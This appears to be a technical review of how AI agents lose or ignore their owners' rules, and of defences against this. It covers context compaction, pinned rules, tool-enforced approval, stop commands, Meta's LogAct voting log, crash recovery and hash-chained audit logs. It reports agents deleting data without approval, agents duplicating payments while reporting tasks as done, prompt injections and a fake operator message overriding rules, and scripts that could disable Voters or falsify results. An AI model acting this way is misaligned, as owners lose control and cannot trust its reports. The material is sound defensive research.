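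With the rule still in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 19% of its episodes and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 each did so in 59%. Each model's rate is based on only 27 episodes.

Chen also tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. When GLM-5.1 worked from a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, it never did. Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. With summaries by GLM, violations stayed between 7 and 13% whichever model acted. With a summary by DeepSeek, GLM broke the rule in 53% of runs, so its clean record came from how it summarised, not from greater caution. *The Missing Boundary*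 (2026) found that agents overstepped their limits in 87% of runs when compaction left out the constraints and in none when it kept them.

The effect of compaction depended on where the rule was placed. Chen gave three models the same company rules through different channels and compared violations before and after compaction. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rules were in a user's message, as Yue's rule was, by 45 when they were in a stored memory, and by 33 when they came from a tool's output. It did not rise when the rules were in the system message, which the harness does not compact.

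The increase in violations also depended on the kind of rule. It was 50 points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but only 6 for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Deleting old newsletters is normally helpful, so an agent that has lost its owner's rule against it has no general caution to stop it.

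The 30% figure depends on very short summaries. When Chen raised the summary limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Summaries in ordinary use are longer, but they also have to cover much more history.

### How often compaction drops a rule

Estimates of how often compaction drops a rule range from about one in five to more than four in five, largely because the studies compacted very different material. The highest estimate comes from Wang and colleagues, who inserted 15 different rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens and found that compaction kept 17% of them on average. Two methods that shorten text without using a language model to summarise it kept almost none of the rules, while GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst.

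Some of these histories were also artificial. Wang and colleagues built each chat history from about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as irrelevant by the last. But they also tested 126 rules that people had written in real software bug reports, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those. In most settings, rules survived more often if they were near the end of the history or if the user had marked them as important. In one set of histories, compaction at 10,000 tokens kept around 90%.

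Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on longer work. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, one of which forbade internet access. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Across the models, the first summary in a run left out an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth left out 1.93. The cheating that occurred began before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain it.

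The same researchers examined 44 real sessions between people and Claude Code, in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the prohibitions. An agent can also rediscover a forgotten feature by reading the project's files, but an instruction like "ask before deleting" may exist only in the conversation.

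This also makes the loss easy to overlook. Salle and colleagues varied how early the harness compacted the context, and the benchmark scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. A developer who judged compaction by task scores would conclude that it was working well.

The migration needs about five compactions even with a million-token window. If each compaction had a 37% chance of dropping the engineer's rule, the rule would survive all five in about one run in ten (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10). The rule's true chance of surviving is probably higher, because once it is in one short summary, the model can easily copy it into the next.

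In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) measured the effect of repeated compaction. They compacted 20 sets of instruction files that developers had written for their agents, using Claude Code's compaction command and Sonnet 4.6, which they asked to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round at half length, 53% of the rules remained, and after five rounds, 10% remained. These figures probably overstate the loss in daily use, because harnesses usually supply such files afresh on every call instead of compacting them. Zerhoudi and colleagues also cut summaries to the length limit before counting, so any rule past the limit counted as lost.

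### Rules that weaken without compaction

Agents can also stop following a rule that is still in the context window. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials with 12 models and no compaction. At the start of a simulated debugging session, each model read a policy with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points.

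Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn, 33% at the sixteenth and 20% at the twenty-fifth, but it included the required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Gamage attributes this to the model having to suppress a habit at every step to obey a prohibition, while the instruction loses influence as it gets further back in the context.

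The evidence for such a general claim is thin. The drop from 73% to 33% concerns one formatting rule in one model. That model's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, to 53%, but it followed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time throughout. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules in every trial without added material. Once a response contains bullet points, a model may also copy its own earlier format, which has no close parallel in deleting emails.

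The two problems need different solutions. A larger context window would postpone compaction, but it would not help when the model can still read a rule but no longer follows it. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every few turns, although the trials did not test this.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Several methods keep a rule in front of the model after compaction without relying on the summary to include it.

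| Method | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the rule: store its exact words and re-insert them after every compaction | Forbidden actions (Chen) | 30% | 0% |
| Restate the rule once, in the first message after compaction | Sessions with unapproved deletions (Wang and colleagues) | 30% | 13% |
| Collect rules from the user's messages and add the list to the summary | Answers that respect the rule (Wang and colleagues) | 54% | 93–96% |
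| Sort text by type and keep rules word for word | Rules kept at half length (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 53% | 100% |
| Find rules by their wording and re-insert them after compression | Rules kept at a quarter of the length (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 18% | 65% |

Chen's pinned rules took up only about 47 tokens, and they didn't make the agents overcautious. Agents with a pinned rule carried out 99% of the actions that the rule allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history. Users can get much the same effect by writing a rule into an instruction file that the harness loads on every call, instead of typing it into the chat.

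Recognising what to pin is harder. Chen's harness started with a clearly stated rule, but people mention rules in passing, as Yue did in the second half of a sentence. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message separately and copy any lasting rule into a list. It caught between 90 and 95% of the rules. They measured compliance by having a model choose between two answers, one of which respected the rule. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 54% in the table means that compaction had removed nearly all of the rule's effect.

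Zerhoudi and colleagues sort every item in an agent's stored text into one of five types: rules, procedures, factual beliefs, preferences and past events. Their program keeps rules and procedures unchanged, shortens beliefs and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders. If the rules don't fit in the available space, the program marks the result as unsafe instead of silently dropping some rules.

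Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the 100% in the table using only the rules that their classifier had labelled. The program uses the same kind of labels to decide what to keep, so a rule that the classifier overlooked could disappear without lowering the score. In a separate test, GPT-5.4-mini recognised every rule phrased as a command but only 62% of those phrased as statements of fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Asking the model whether some action would become unsafe without the sentence raised the 62% to 90%.

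Sorting by type also helps when an agent searches an external memory for its rules. A search ranks text by how closely it resembles the query, so a question about refunds might return ten old refund cases and miss the rule that limits refunds. On a collection of 1,033 items, the best language model that Zerhoudi and colleagues tested returned 61% of the applicable rules in its first 20 results. When the program put applicable rules first regardless of resemblance, the figure rose to 96%.

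### Approval that the tool enforces

In 13 of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the newest message contained the restated rule. Chen's agents followed their pinned rules every time. Differences in the models or in the rules may explain the different results. Chen's agents had to refuse a request that the rule plainly forbade. The email agent's rule allowed deletion with permission, and its summary could present deletion as its task, so it could have taken "continue" as permission.

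A harness can avoid this ambiguity by handling the approval itself. The agent proposes a list of emails to delete, which the harness stores and shows to the owner. The owner approves some or all of them on a screen the agent can't operate. When the agent later calls the deletion tool, the tool checks the approved list and refuses to delete any email that isn't on it. Compaction can still remove the approval rule from the agent's context, but the tool will still block unapproved deletions. None of these experiments tested this remedy, so the case for it rests on how permissions work in other software and on the 13 sessions in which a reminder failed.

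The check has to cover every route to the mailbox. Yue's agent worked through a command line, so it could have bypassed a "delete email" tool with a built-in check by running a different mail program. A safer design would give the agent read-only credentials and let only a separate program delete email, after checking for approval. LogAct goes further and has voters approve or block each action before it runs.

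The owner's approval should also reach the agent through a trusted channel outside its context window, which Chen concludes operators need. When Chen added a message that posed as an operator update and declared the pinned rules superseded, violations rose from 0 to 17%. An explicit note that conversation could not override the rules only reduced this to 10%. If the operator's updates are only text in the context window, the model can't reliably tell a real one from a fake one.

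### A stop command outside the conversation

Yue ran into a similar problem when she tried to stop the agent, because she typed her instructions into the conversation. According to OpenClaw's *queue steering* documentation, when an ordinary message arrives while the agent is working, Pi by default executes the whole batch of tool calls the model has requested before it checks for new messages. A command that is already running continues. In two optional modes, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, ordinary messages wait until the run ends.

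Even when the message reaches the model, nothing forces the model to stop. It reads "Do not do that" as more text, alongside a summary that may describe deletion as the task. Yue's posts don't establish whether her messages were waiting in a queue or the model read them and carried on.

OpenClaw already had some stop phrases that the harness recognised before the model read them. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, and the harness now accepts punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" (OpenClaw (2026)). The release notes don't mention Yue, but the phrases closely match hers, and one issue of the Openclaw Newsletter covered both the incident and the release. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes all three of her commands.

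A list of phrases is still a fragile way to stop a program. The phrase must be the whole message, so "stop, you're deleting my invoices" would presumably go to the model as an ordinary message. The same documentation tells users to ask the agent to end any processes it has started in the background, so stopping those processes once again depends on the agent's cooperation.

A stop button would avoid the need to guess what a message means. When the owner presses it, the harness should refuse all further tool calls and end all running processes, including background ones, without calling the model. The button also has to work from wherever the owner is. Yue had her phone in her hand, but the only effective control was on the Mac mini. If the harness has stopped responding, the owner needs another way to cut off the agent's access, such as revoking its credentials in the email account's settings.

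## LogAct, a design from Meta that records actions before they run

An instruction like Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" works only while the text containing it remains. A separate program that checks each action before it runs can apply the same rule without depending on that text. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into several programs that communicate through a shared append-only log. One program records the model's proposed action, others vote on it, and the action runs only if the votes allow it.

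Recording actions before they run is also meant to help after a crash, because the log already contains the action that was under way. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a half-migrated database, the same situation that the 2 a.m. failure created with table 212.

### Why established recovery methods fit agents badly

Software engineers have recovered from crashes for decades, and LogAct borrows from four of their methods.

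In write-ahead logging, a database writes a description of each change to a log before making the change, so that after a crash it can finish or undo any incomplete changes. This works because the database can identify the rows a change affects and reverse it. An agent's action, however, can be any program. If the model writes a script that copies a table, restarts a service and emails the engineer, the script contains no instructions that the recovery software could use to undo it.

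In a replicated state machine, several computers each apply the same commands in the same order to their own full copy of the data, so if one fails, another can continue. But the migration agent works on the company's one real database, so a replacement that replayed all the commands since Monday would copy 211 tables a second time.

Checkpoint-and-restore returns a system to its last checkpoint after a failure, and suits work that stays inside a sandbox. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together, and lets the agent keep what it learned from the abandoned attempt. But restoring a checkpoint cannot unsend an email, and restoring a live database would erase every order customers placed since the checkpoint.

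A durable workflow records the result of each step. After a crash, it reruns the program, using the recorded results until it reaches the point of failure. Balakrishnan and colleagues object that developers must lay out the steps in advance and write an undo procedure for each, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes.

Temporal (2025), the company behind the best-known such system, disputes the claim about laying out the steps. Only the code that coordinates the work has to behave identically on every replay. Model calls and tool calls run as "activities", and according to Temporal's documentation, a replay reuses their stored results. Temporal has a product to sell, but its argument is sound, because "call the model, run what it requests, repeat" is a fixed program even if every run takes a different path. If the machine fails during an activity, however, the history has no result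 for it, which leaves the same uncertainty as with table 212.

Checkpoints can also do better than this account suggests. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing while an agent handled simulated retail support tasks. Checkpoint-and-replay completed 16 of 30 tasks (53%) without leaving errors behind, and their own system, Atomix, completed 17 (57%). Six other methods completed between 0 and 7%.

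Atomix has a clearer advantage with irreversible actions. It groups related actions, such as booking a flight and a hotel and then emailing a confirmation. It makes the bookings immediately and cancels them if a later step fails, but holds back the email until the whole group has succeeded. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should have.

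### One action from proposal to result

A LogAct agent has four kinds of component. The Driver calls the model, the Voters judge proposed actions, the Decider applies the voting policy, and the Executor carries out approved actions. They all use a log called the AgentBus. Every entry has a type, and each component may add and read only certain types.

Suppose the migration agent is working from the summary that lost the engineer's rule about deletion, and the old server's disk is nearly full. The company has also put the rule into a Voter.

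1. The Driver sends the model the latest result and stores the model's reply. The reply contains a command to delete the export files from 2019, and the Driver appends this command to the log as an "intention".
2. The Voter reads the intention, finds a deletion on the old server that the engineer hasn't approved, and appends a vote against it.
3. The Decider reads the vote and appends an "abort".
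4. The Executor acts only on "commit" entries, so it does nothing. The Driver passes the abort to the model, which proposes moving the files to another disk instead.
5. The Voter accepts this, the Decider appends a commit, and the Executor moves the files and appends the result. The Driver sends that result to the model, and the cycle starts again.

| Entry | Who may append it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
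| Mail | Users and other agents | Driver |
| Inference output | Driver | Driver, and Voters if needed |
| Intention | Driver | Voters |
| Vote | Voters | Decider, and other Voters if needed |
| Commit | Decider | Executor |
| Abort | Decider | Driver |
| Result | Executor | Driver |
| Policy | Administrators | All components |

The policy entries determine how many votes an action needs. The Decider may commit every action automatically, follow the first vote it receives, or combine the votes of a rule-based Voter and one that uses a language model. Administrators can change the policy during a run. In one demonstration, they added a rule-based Voter after 312 seconds and a model-based Voter after 655 seconds, without restarting the agent.

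A policy entry would also have helped Yue more than a chat message. In LogAct, a message that arrives during an action waits until the next model call, much as it did in OpenClaw, and the model may still ignore it. With a policy entry, an administrator could make every action depend on a Voter that rejects everything. No later action would run, although the current one would continue until somebody stopped the Executor.

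A vote must also apply to one exact action. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a related system that stores each proposal and its verdict in a signed log before allowing the action to take effect. While designing an experiment, Arslan found that the system could count an approval for one proposal towards a different one, so a person's approval of 100 carried over to 1,000,000. Janus had passed its own audit with this fault, and Arslan found five ways around the first fix.

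Even a correctly matched vote depends on the information the Voter receives. Arslan points out that if a model misreads a loan request for 40,000 as one for 4,000, every check in Janus runs on the smaller amount. A LogAct Voter is less exposed to this error when the intention is the literal command, but it can still misjudge a long script.

### Consistency, Safety and Enforced-Safety

Balakrishnan and colleagues trust neither the user's request nor the model nor anything the agent reads. They then ask what the log can still guarantee. Let *I*₁, *I*₂, …, *I*ₙ be the committed intentions in order, and let *L*ₖ be the first *k* of them. *E*₀ is the environment at the start, and *E*ₖ is the environment after the Executor has supposedly carried out *L*ₖ. If run(*L*ₖ, *E*₀) stands for the result of carrying out those actions faithfully, Consistency means that

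*E*ₖ = run(*L*ₖ, *E*₀) for every *k* ≤ *n*.

In other words, the databases and servers are in exactly the state that the log implies.

Safety concerns what the actions do. Let *S* be a set of conditions that an administrator wants to hold at all times, such as "the old server still has all 340 tables". The log is safe if

run(*L*ₖ, *E*₀) satisfies *S* for every *k* ≤ *n*,

so no committed action, carried out as written, ever breaks a condition. Real Voters check only an approximation of these conditions, *S*′. Enforced-Safety is the same requirement with *S*′ in place of *S*, and it is the most that a LogAct agent can promise.

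These definitions assume that nobody else changes the environment, but customers keep placing orders throughout the migration. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore add a weaker version, in which the agent must never turn a state that satisfies the conditions into one that doesn't. Outside changes can also make a Voter's checks out of date. If a Voter compares the two servers at 11 p.m., finds that the totals match and approves the switchover, a new order may arrive before the switchover runs. The action is safer if it blocks new orders, compares the totals and switches only if they match. The Voter can then check that the script contains those steps.

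#### When a Voter makes a mistake

Suppose the Voter's rule blocks the commands for deleting files and dropping tables, but whoever wrote it forgot TRUNCATE, a database command that empties a table without removing it. The agent proposes a script containing TRUNCATE, and the Voter approves it.

If the script only empties a table, Safety fails, but Consistency and Enforced-Safety hold. The log contains the exact command, so the engineer can see which table the agent emptied and when. Recovering the rows depends on whether the company has a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

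A script could also alter the Executor, for example by making it report "row counts match" after every future check. Consistency then fails, because the log no longer matches what is on the servers. The Voters still work and every committed action still passes their rules, but nobody can rely on the results.

The worst case is a script that changes the Voters or the Decider. If it replaces the Voter's rules with an empty file, the log will still record every later action accurately, but all of them will pass.

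This is why LogAct calls for separate infrastructure and separate identities. The Executor runs code that a model wrote, so it must have no access to the machines that run the Voters and the Decider, and its credentials must not allow it to append votes or commits. By default, model-based Voters can't inspect the environment, because text planted there could influence them. The four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined lacked this kind of separation.

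The published tests only partly followed this design. The Voters and the Decider ran in separate processes from the Executor, but the Driver and the Executor ran together, so code that took over the Executor could have tampered with the Driver. The Voters would still have checked any forged intention, but a compromised Driver could have given the model a false history. Of Meta's three implementations, only LogClaw, which was written from scratch, can separate the Driver from the Executor. The tests mainly used an internal harness and Claude Code, which Meta connected to the log through hooks that run before each action.

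#### What the log proves about results

Separation doesn't make the result entries reliable, because the Executor writes them. Suppose the log contains a commit to copy table 87, followed by the result "9,412 rows copied". The commit shows that the Decider approved the copy, but the row count comes from the Executor, which may have failed or been altered. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that someone could in principle compare the environment with the log, but they didn't build a program to do so. In the migration, an independent row count would provide this check.

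A commit doesn't prove that the action ran, either. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and stores each decision before returning it. Shaw sent it 155,946 requests while crashing, freezing or slowing down parts of the system, and every decision that a client received was on record. But the service also recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client software's two-second timeout. If that software is set to refuse calls after a timeout, the record will include permitted calls that never ran.

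The entry must also reach permanent storage before the action runs. When Shaw let the database confirm entries shortly before writing them to disk, crashes in five runs destroyed seven decisions that clients had already received. LogAct's simplest AgentBus keeps its entries in memory and would lose all of them in a crash.

### Recovery without running an action twice

The Driver waits for a result or an abort before it proposes another action, so the log never has more than one unfinished action. When the machine fails while copying table 212, the log ends with an intention to copy the table, a vote in favour and a commit, but no result. The recovery therefore has only this one uncertain action to resolve.

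The Voters, the Decider and the Driver are easy to restart. Each loads a saved snapshot of its state and reads the log from that point on. The log contains the model's earlier replies, so the Driver can rebuild the conversation exactly without calling the model again.

However, a network fault can make a working machine look dead, and it may come back after its replacement has started. Two Deciders do no harm, because they reach the same decision from the same votes and the Executor ignores duplicates. Two Drivers would each propose their own actions, so a new Driver begins by appending an entry that names it as the only valid Driver, a technique called fencing. If this entry is at position 9 and an intention from the old Driver arrives at position 10, every component ignores the intention.

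The Executor is difficult because its effects are outside the log. LogAct aims for at-most-once execution, meaning that an action may run once or not at all, but never twice. Many systems instead repeat a request until it succeeds, which is safe only if the request is idempotent, meaning that running it five times has the same effect as running it once. "Set the website's database address to the new server" is idempotent, but repeating "add these 5,000 rows" would add the rows again.

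A restarted Executor therefore appends a special result entry to report the restart and doesn't rerun the last commit. The Driver passes this entry to the model, which might again propose a row count and a fresh copy for table 212. Each step goes through the Voters like any other action. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this semantic recovery and acknowledge that it can't guarantee a clean result.

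The old Executor may also still be copying rows. The log's fencing can't stop a database command that is already running, so the company must cut off the old machine's access to the database or use operations that tolerate duplicates.

#### How a restored agent pays twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when an agent forgets an action it has already taken. In one example, a user tells an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number and the bank completes the transfer. Bob controls the service that confirms receipts, and he makes it return a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The harness then restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent tries again with a new reference number, the bank treats this as a new transfer, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

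When Zheng and colleagues ran a test with a simulated bank, all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the 10 without a restore. They also found reports of problems with tool side effects, such as repeated emails and charges, in 12 agent frameworks. LogAct offers some protection because its log is stored outside the agent's checkpoint, so the committed transfer would still be in the log after a restore.

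#### Why checking before a retry may not be enough

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no method of checking the bank account before paying again can always work. Suppose a payment request times out, and the agent can't tell whether it was lost or is only slow. Let *T* be the longest the agent takes to finish the task when the request was lost, and λ the time a completed payment takes to show up in the account.

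If the request was lost, the agent can finish only by sending it again, so it does this at some point before *T*. Suppose instead that the request was slow and takes effect after a delay δ > *T* + λ. Every check the agent makes before *T* returns the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent sends it again and both requests take effect. Waiting solves the problem only if the delay has a known upper limit.

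Li also tested nine models on simulated services, with instructions to carry out each action exactly once. When a write succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, which is another reason not to treat an agent's report as evidence.

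The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client sends with a request. The service carries out requests with the same key at most once, however many copies arrive. When Li's services accepted keys for every write, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left out the key on the first attempt or changed it when retrying.

LogAct's Executor could use an intention's position in the log as its key. But a retry proposed by the model is a new intention with a new position. The harness would have to detect that the retry repeats an earlier action and attach the original key, and Balakrishnan and colleagues don't describe a way to do this.

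#### When the model leads the recovery

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent's attempt to recover did harm that remained at the end of the run. The rate is 24.6% after adjusting for how the sample was drawn. Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 repeated an earlier action, four deleted existing data, such as the contents of a shopping cart, and six made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

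Trofimov and Novikov also had a model label its own operations so that the harness could block repeats. In a pilot with 17 cases, this did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new label on each attempt.

These agents had no Voters and were recovering from errors in their own code, so the figures don't measure LogAct, but they suggest what its Voters would have to catch. A rule that looked only for repeated calls found 41% of the harmful recoveries and couldn't recognise a first-time deletion or a wrong order. A Voter on the migration would need to compare each recovery step with the task as well as with earlier log entries.

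Preventing duplicates also doesn't reveal whether an action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed a tool-running system at chosen points and replayed its requests. With all safeguards on, the system repeated none of 200 actions, compared with 117 of 200 in each simpler version. Xu then switched off the system's check of what the target had received. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came after the action had taken effect, the system couldn't determine the outcome. In the migration, a system without that check would avoid copying table 212 twice but couldn't report whether the table was complete.

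Xu's full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the version without safeguards. This slowdown would affect an agent less, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. A LogAct agent took 30 seconds to write, compile and run a short C program, and most of that time was spent on model calls. The log grew by about 80 kilobytes, of which 70 were the harness's system prompt.

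### The prompt injection test

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the Voters on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent office-style tasks and plants text in its tool results to divert it. They ran an unnamed 2024 model with and without Voters, and a newer model without them.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model, no Voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
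| 2024 model, rule-based Voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| 2024 model, rule-based and model-based Voters | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no Voters | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

In the remaining 1.4% of attacks, the attacker only asked the agent to include something in its reply. The agent took no action on its environment, so there was no intention for the Voters to block.

Balakrishnan and colleagues had a language model write the rules after reading the 2024 model's runs on AgentDojo, the same test used to measure the fall from 48.2%. This makes the fall less impressive, and they call the result "unsurprising". The rules also blocked so many legitimate actions that the agent completed only about half of its tasks.

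The second Voter undid most of this damage. It used the same 2024 model as the agent, and the harness consulted it only when the rule-based Voter had rejected an action. If the second Voter approved, the action went ahead. Because it ran only after a rejection, token use was only 13% higher than for the agent without Voters.

But the arrangement gives up the main advantage of a fixed rule, which is that planted text can't fool it. The model-based Voter read the tool results that contained the attacks, and its approval was enough to overrule the rule-based Voter. An attacker who can persuade the agent has a fair chance of persuading another copy of the same model. No additional attacks succeeded in this test, but they were written to fool an agent, not a Voter. For a rule like "no deletions on the old server", the company should require both Voters to agree, which LogAct's policies allow,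 and let a model overrule only less important rules.

The newer model resisted every attack without any Voters and completed more tasks. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included AgentDojo, since the benchmark came out before the model. Either way, the test can't show how much protection Voters add to this model, because no attacks succeeded without them.

*AutoDojo* (2026) found the same with Claude Haiku 4.5: fixed attacks in the style of AgentDojo succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence. Many defences that had stopped the fixed attacks became substantially weaker when *AutoDojo* generated attacks that adapted to them. Rules based on recordings of old attacks seem especially vulnerable to adaptive attacks. The figures for useful work may also be too favourable. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks whose steps change as the agent works. Under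 attack, GPT-4o completed about half of these tasks with no defence, and every added defence lowered that share sharply. Meta SecAlign, a separate model trained to resist injections, did best, completing 53.4% of the tasks, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo.

### The recovery and group tests

For the recovery test, Balakrishnan and colleagues had an agent compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of the contents, for each of 2,000 folders. This usually took one to two minutes. They repeated the task until the eighth run exceeded a three-minute limit, then stopped that run with 1,184 folders done. A second agent then received the first agent's intentions from the log, with instructions to redo the last intention without repeating work and to fix any obvious cause of slowness.

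The second agent counted the lines in the output file and found that 816 folders remained. It saw that the original code listed and sorted every file in each folder's whole directory tree, which is slow on a network drive. It wrote a faster version and tried it on one folder. The inspection took 31 seconds, and processing the remaining 816 folders took 0.36 seconds.

The agent made good use of the log, but this was an easy recovery. Computing a checksum changes nothing outside the output file, so repeating one would have been harmless, and the file showed how far the first agent had got. The test included nothing like a half-copied table or a payment that might still be in transit. The policy also committed every action automatically, so no Voter checked the recovery steps.

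The speed is also somewhat suspicious. The first agent needed about 0.13 seconds per folder, and the second less than half a millisecond. The new code used a function that lists one folder at a time, so the program has to call it again for each subfolder. If it didn't, the last 816 checksums would cover less than the first 1,184. According to the log, the final check reported only the number of lines and a completion message.

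Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried using the logs to coordinate a group of agents. A coordinator and six agents added type annotations, which state what kind of data each variable holds, to a large collection of Python code. In one version, the agents only sent each other messages. In the other, a supervisor agent also regularly read all their logs and sent them useful information. With the supervisor, the group finished 17% more files in the same time and used 41% fewer tokens.

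Early on, the supervisor passed one agent's solutions to build problems on to the others, so they didn't have to work them out themselves. Later it kept agents from working on the same files. Asking the agents to share this information among themselves worked less well, because they stopped following the instruction as their context windows filled up.

This is again a single comparison on one task, and the supervisor creates a risk that the test didn't examine. The supervisor reads every agent's tool output, including any text an attacker has planted there. Its messages arrive in the other agents' logs as mail, the same entry type that carries user requests. An injection that reached one agent could therefore spread to the other five.

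## Hash-chained logs that reveal changes to the record

LogAct's access rules may not stop an administrator, or someone with an administrator's password, from editing an old entry in the stored log. Suppose somebody changes "table 87: 312 rows short" to "table 87: counts match" on Thursday. When the customer reports missing invoices on Friday, the engineer reads the altered line and looks for the fault elsewhere.

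A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect a change to the record, though it may not prevent one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a log for AI agents built from three established techniques: a chain of hashes, a tree of hashes, and a copy of the latest hash stored where the operator can't alter it. The paper also measures what each technique contributes.

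### What Agent Flight Recorder stores

The prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python. It intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight fields. If the migration agent deleted some old export files with the engineer's approval, the event might contain this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposed deleting `/exports/2019` |
| Policy evaluation | Deletion rule, version 3: ask a person |
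| Human approval | The engineer approved at 14:05, with the text of the request |
| Execution | The exact delete command that ran |
| Effects | 48 files gone, no errors |
| Context provenance | The disk report the model had read; production server |
| Code provenance | Versions of the agent program and the deletion tool |
| Delegation provenance | No other agent requested this |

Intent and execution have separate fields because they can differ. If the model proposed deleting `/exports/2019` and the tool deleted all of `/exports`, the engineer can see that the fault was in the tool.

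Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search of an ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the policy field returned just that one. The comparison favours the recorder because the alternative was a plain text search and the researchers planted the failure and wrote the queries.

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that reasoning traces vary between models and may contain private information, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. The engineer can therefore see what the agent proposed and what it had read, but not how it reached its decision.

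The recorder encrypts the full events and stores them apart from the log, which holds only their hashes and a few details such as the time and the tool's name. Each event has its own decryption key, so the company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. But if the company loses the encrypted events, the log shows only that they existed.

### How a hash chain works

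The SHA-256 fingerprint that ESAA computes is a cryptographic hash. It is always 32 bytes long, however much data goes in. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the example of handing someone a file's hash on a piece of paper. They can then download the file over an unreliable connection, compute its hash and check that it matches the written one.

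Hashing each log entry separately would achieve little, because anyone who edits an entry can replace its hash as well. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, *H* is the hash function, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point. The table shows four entries about table 87, with invented four-character hashes.

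| Entry | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 says "counts match" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copied table 87 | 7c1a | 7c1a |
| 2. 312 rows short | 3f90 | e641 |
| 3. Copied again | b25e | 5a0c |
| 4. Counts match | 08d7 | 91bb |

If a forger changes only the text of entry 2, the log still contains the hash 3f90. A program that checks the chain calculates e641 and reports a mismatch. If the forger also replaces 3f90 with e641, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because *H*(e641, "Copied again") is 5a0c and the log contains b25e. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log.

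That is easy for anyone who can write to the whole file, because hashing is fast and the formula is public. Once the log contains all the hashes in the right-hand column, every check passes. The forgery is detectable only if someone has kept the old final hash where the forger can't change it. If the engineer emailed 08d7 to an outside auditor on Wednesday, the auditor will see that the log now ends in 91bb. The company also needs a second copy of the log to find out which entry changed.

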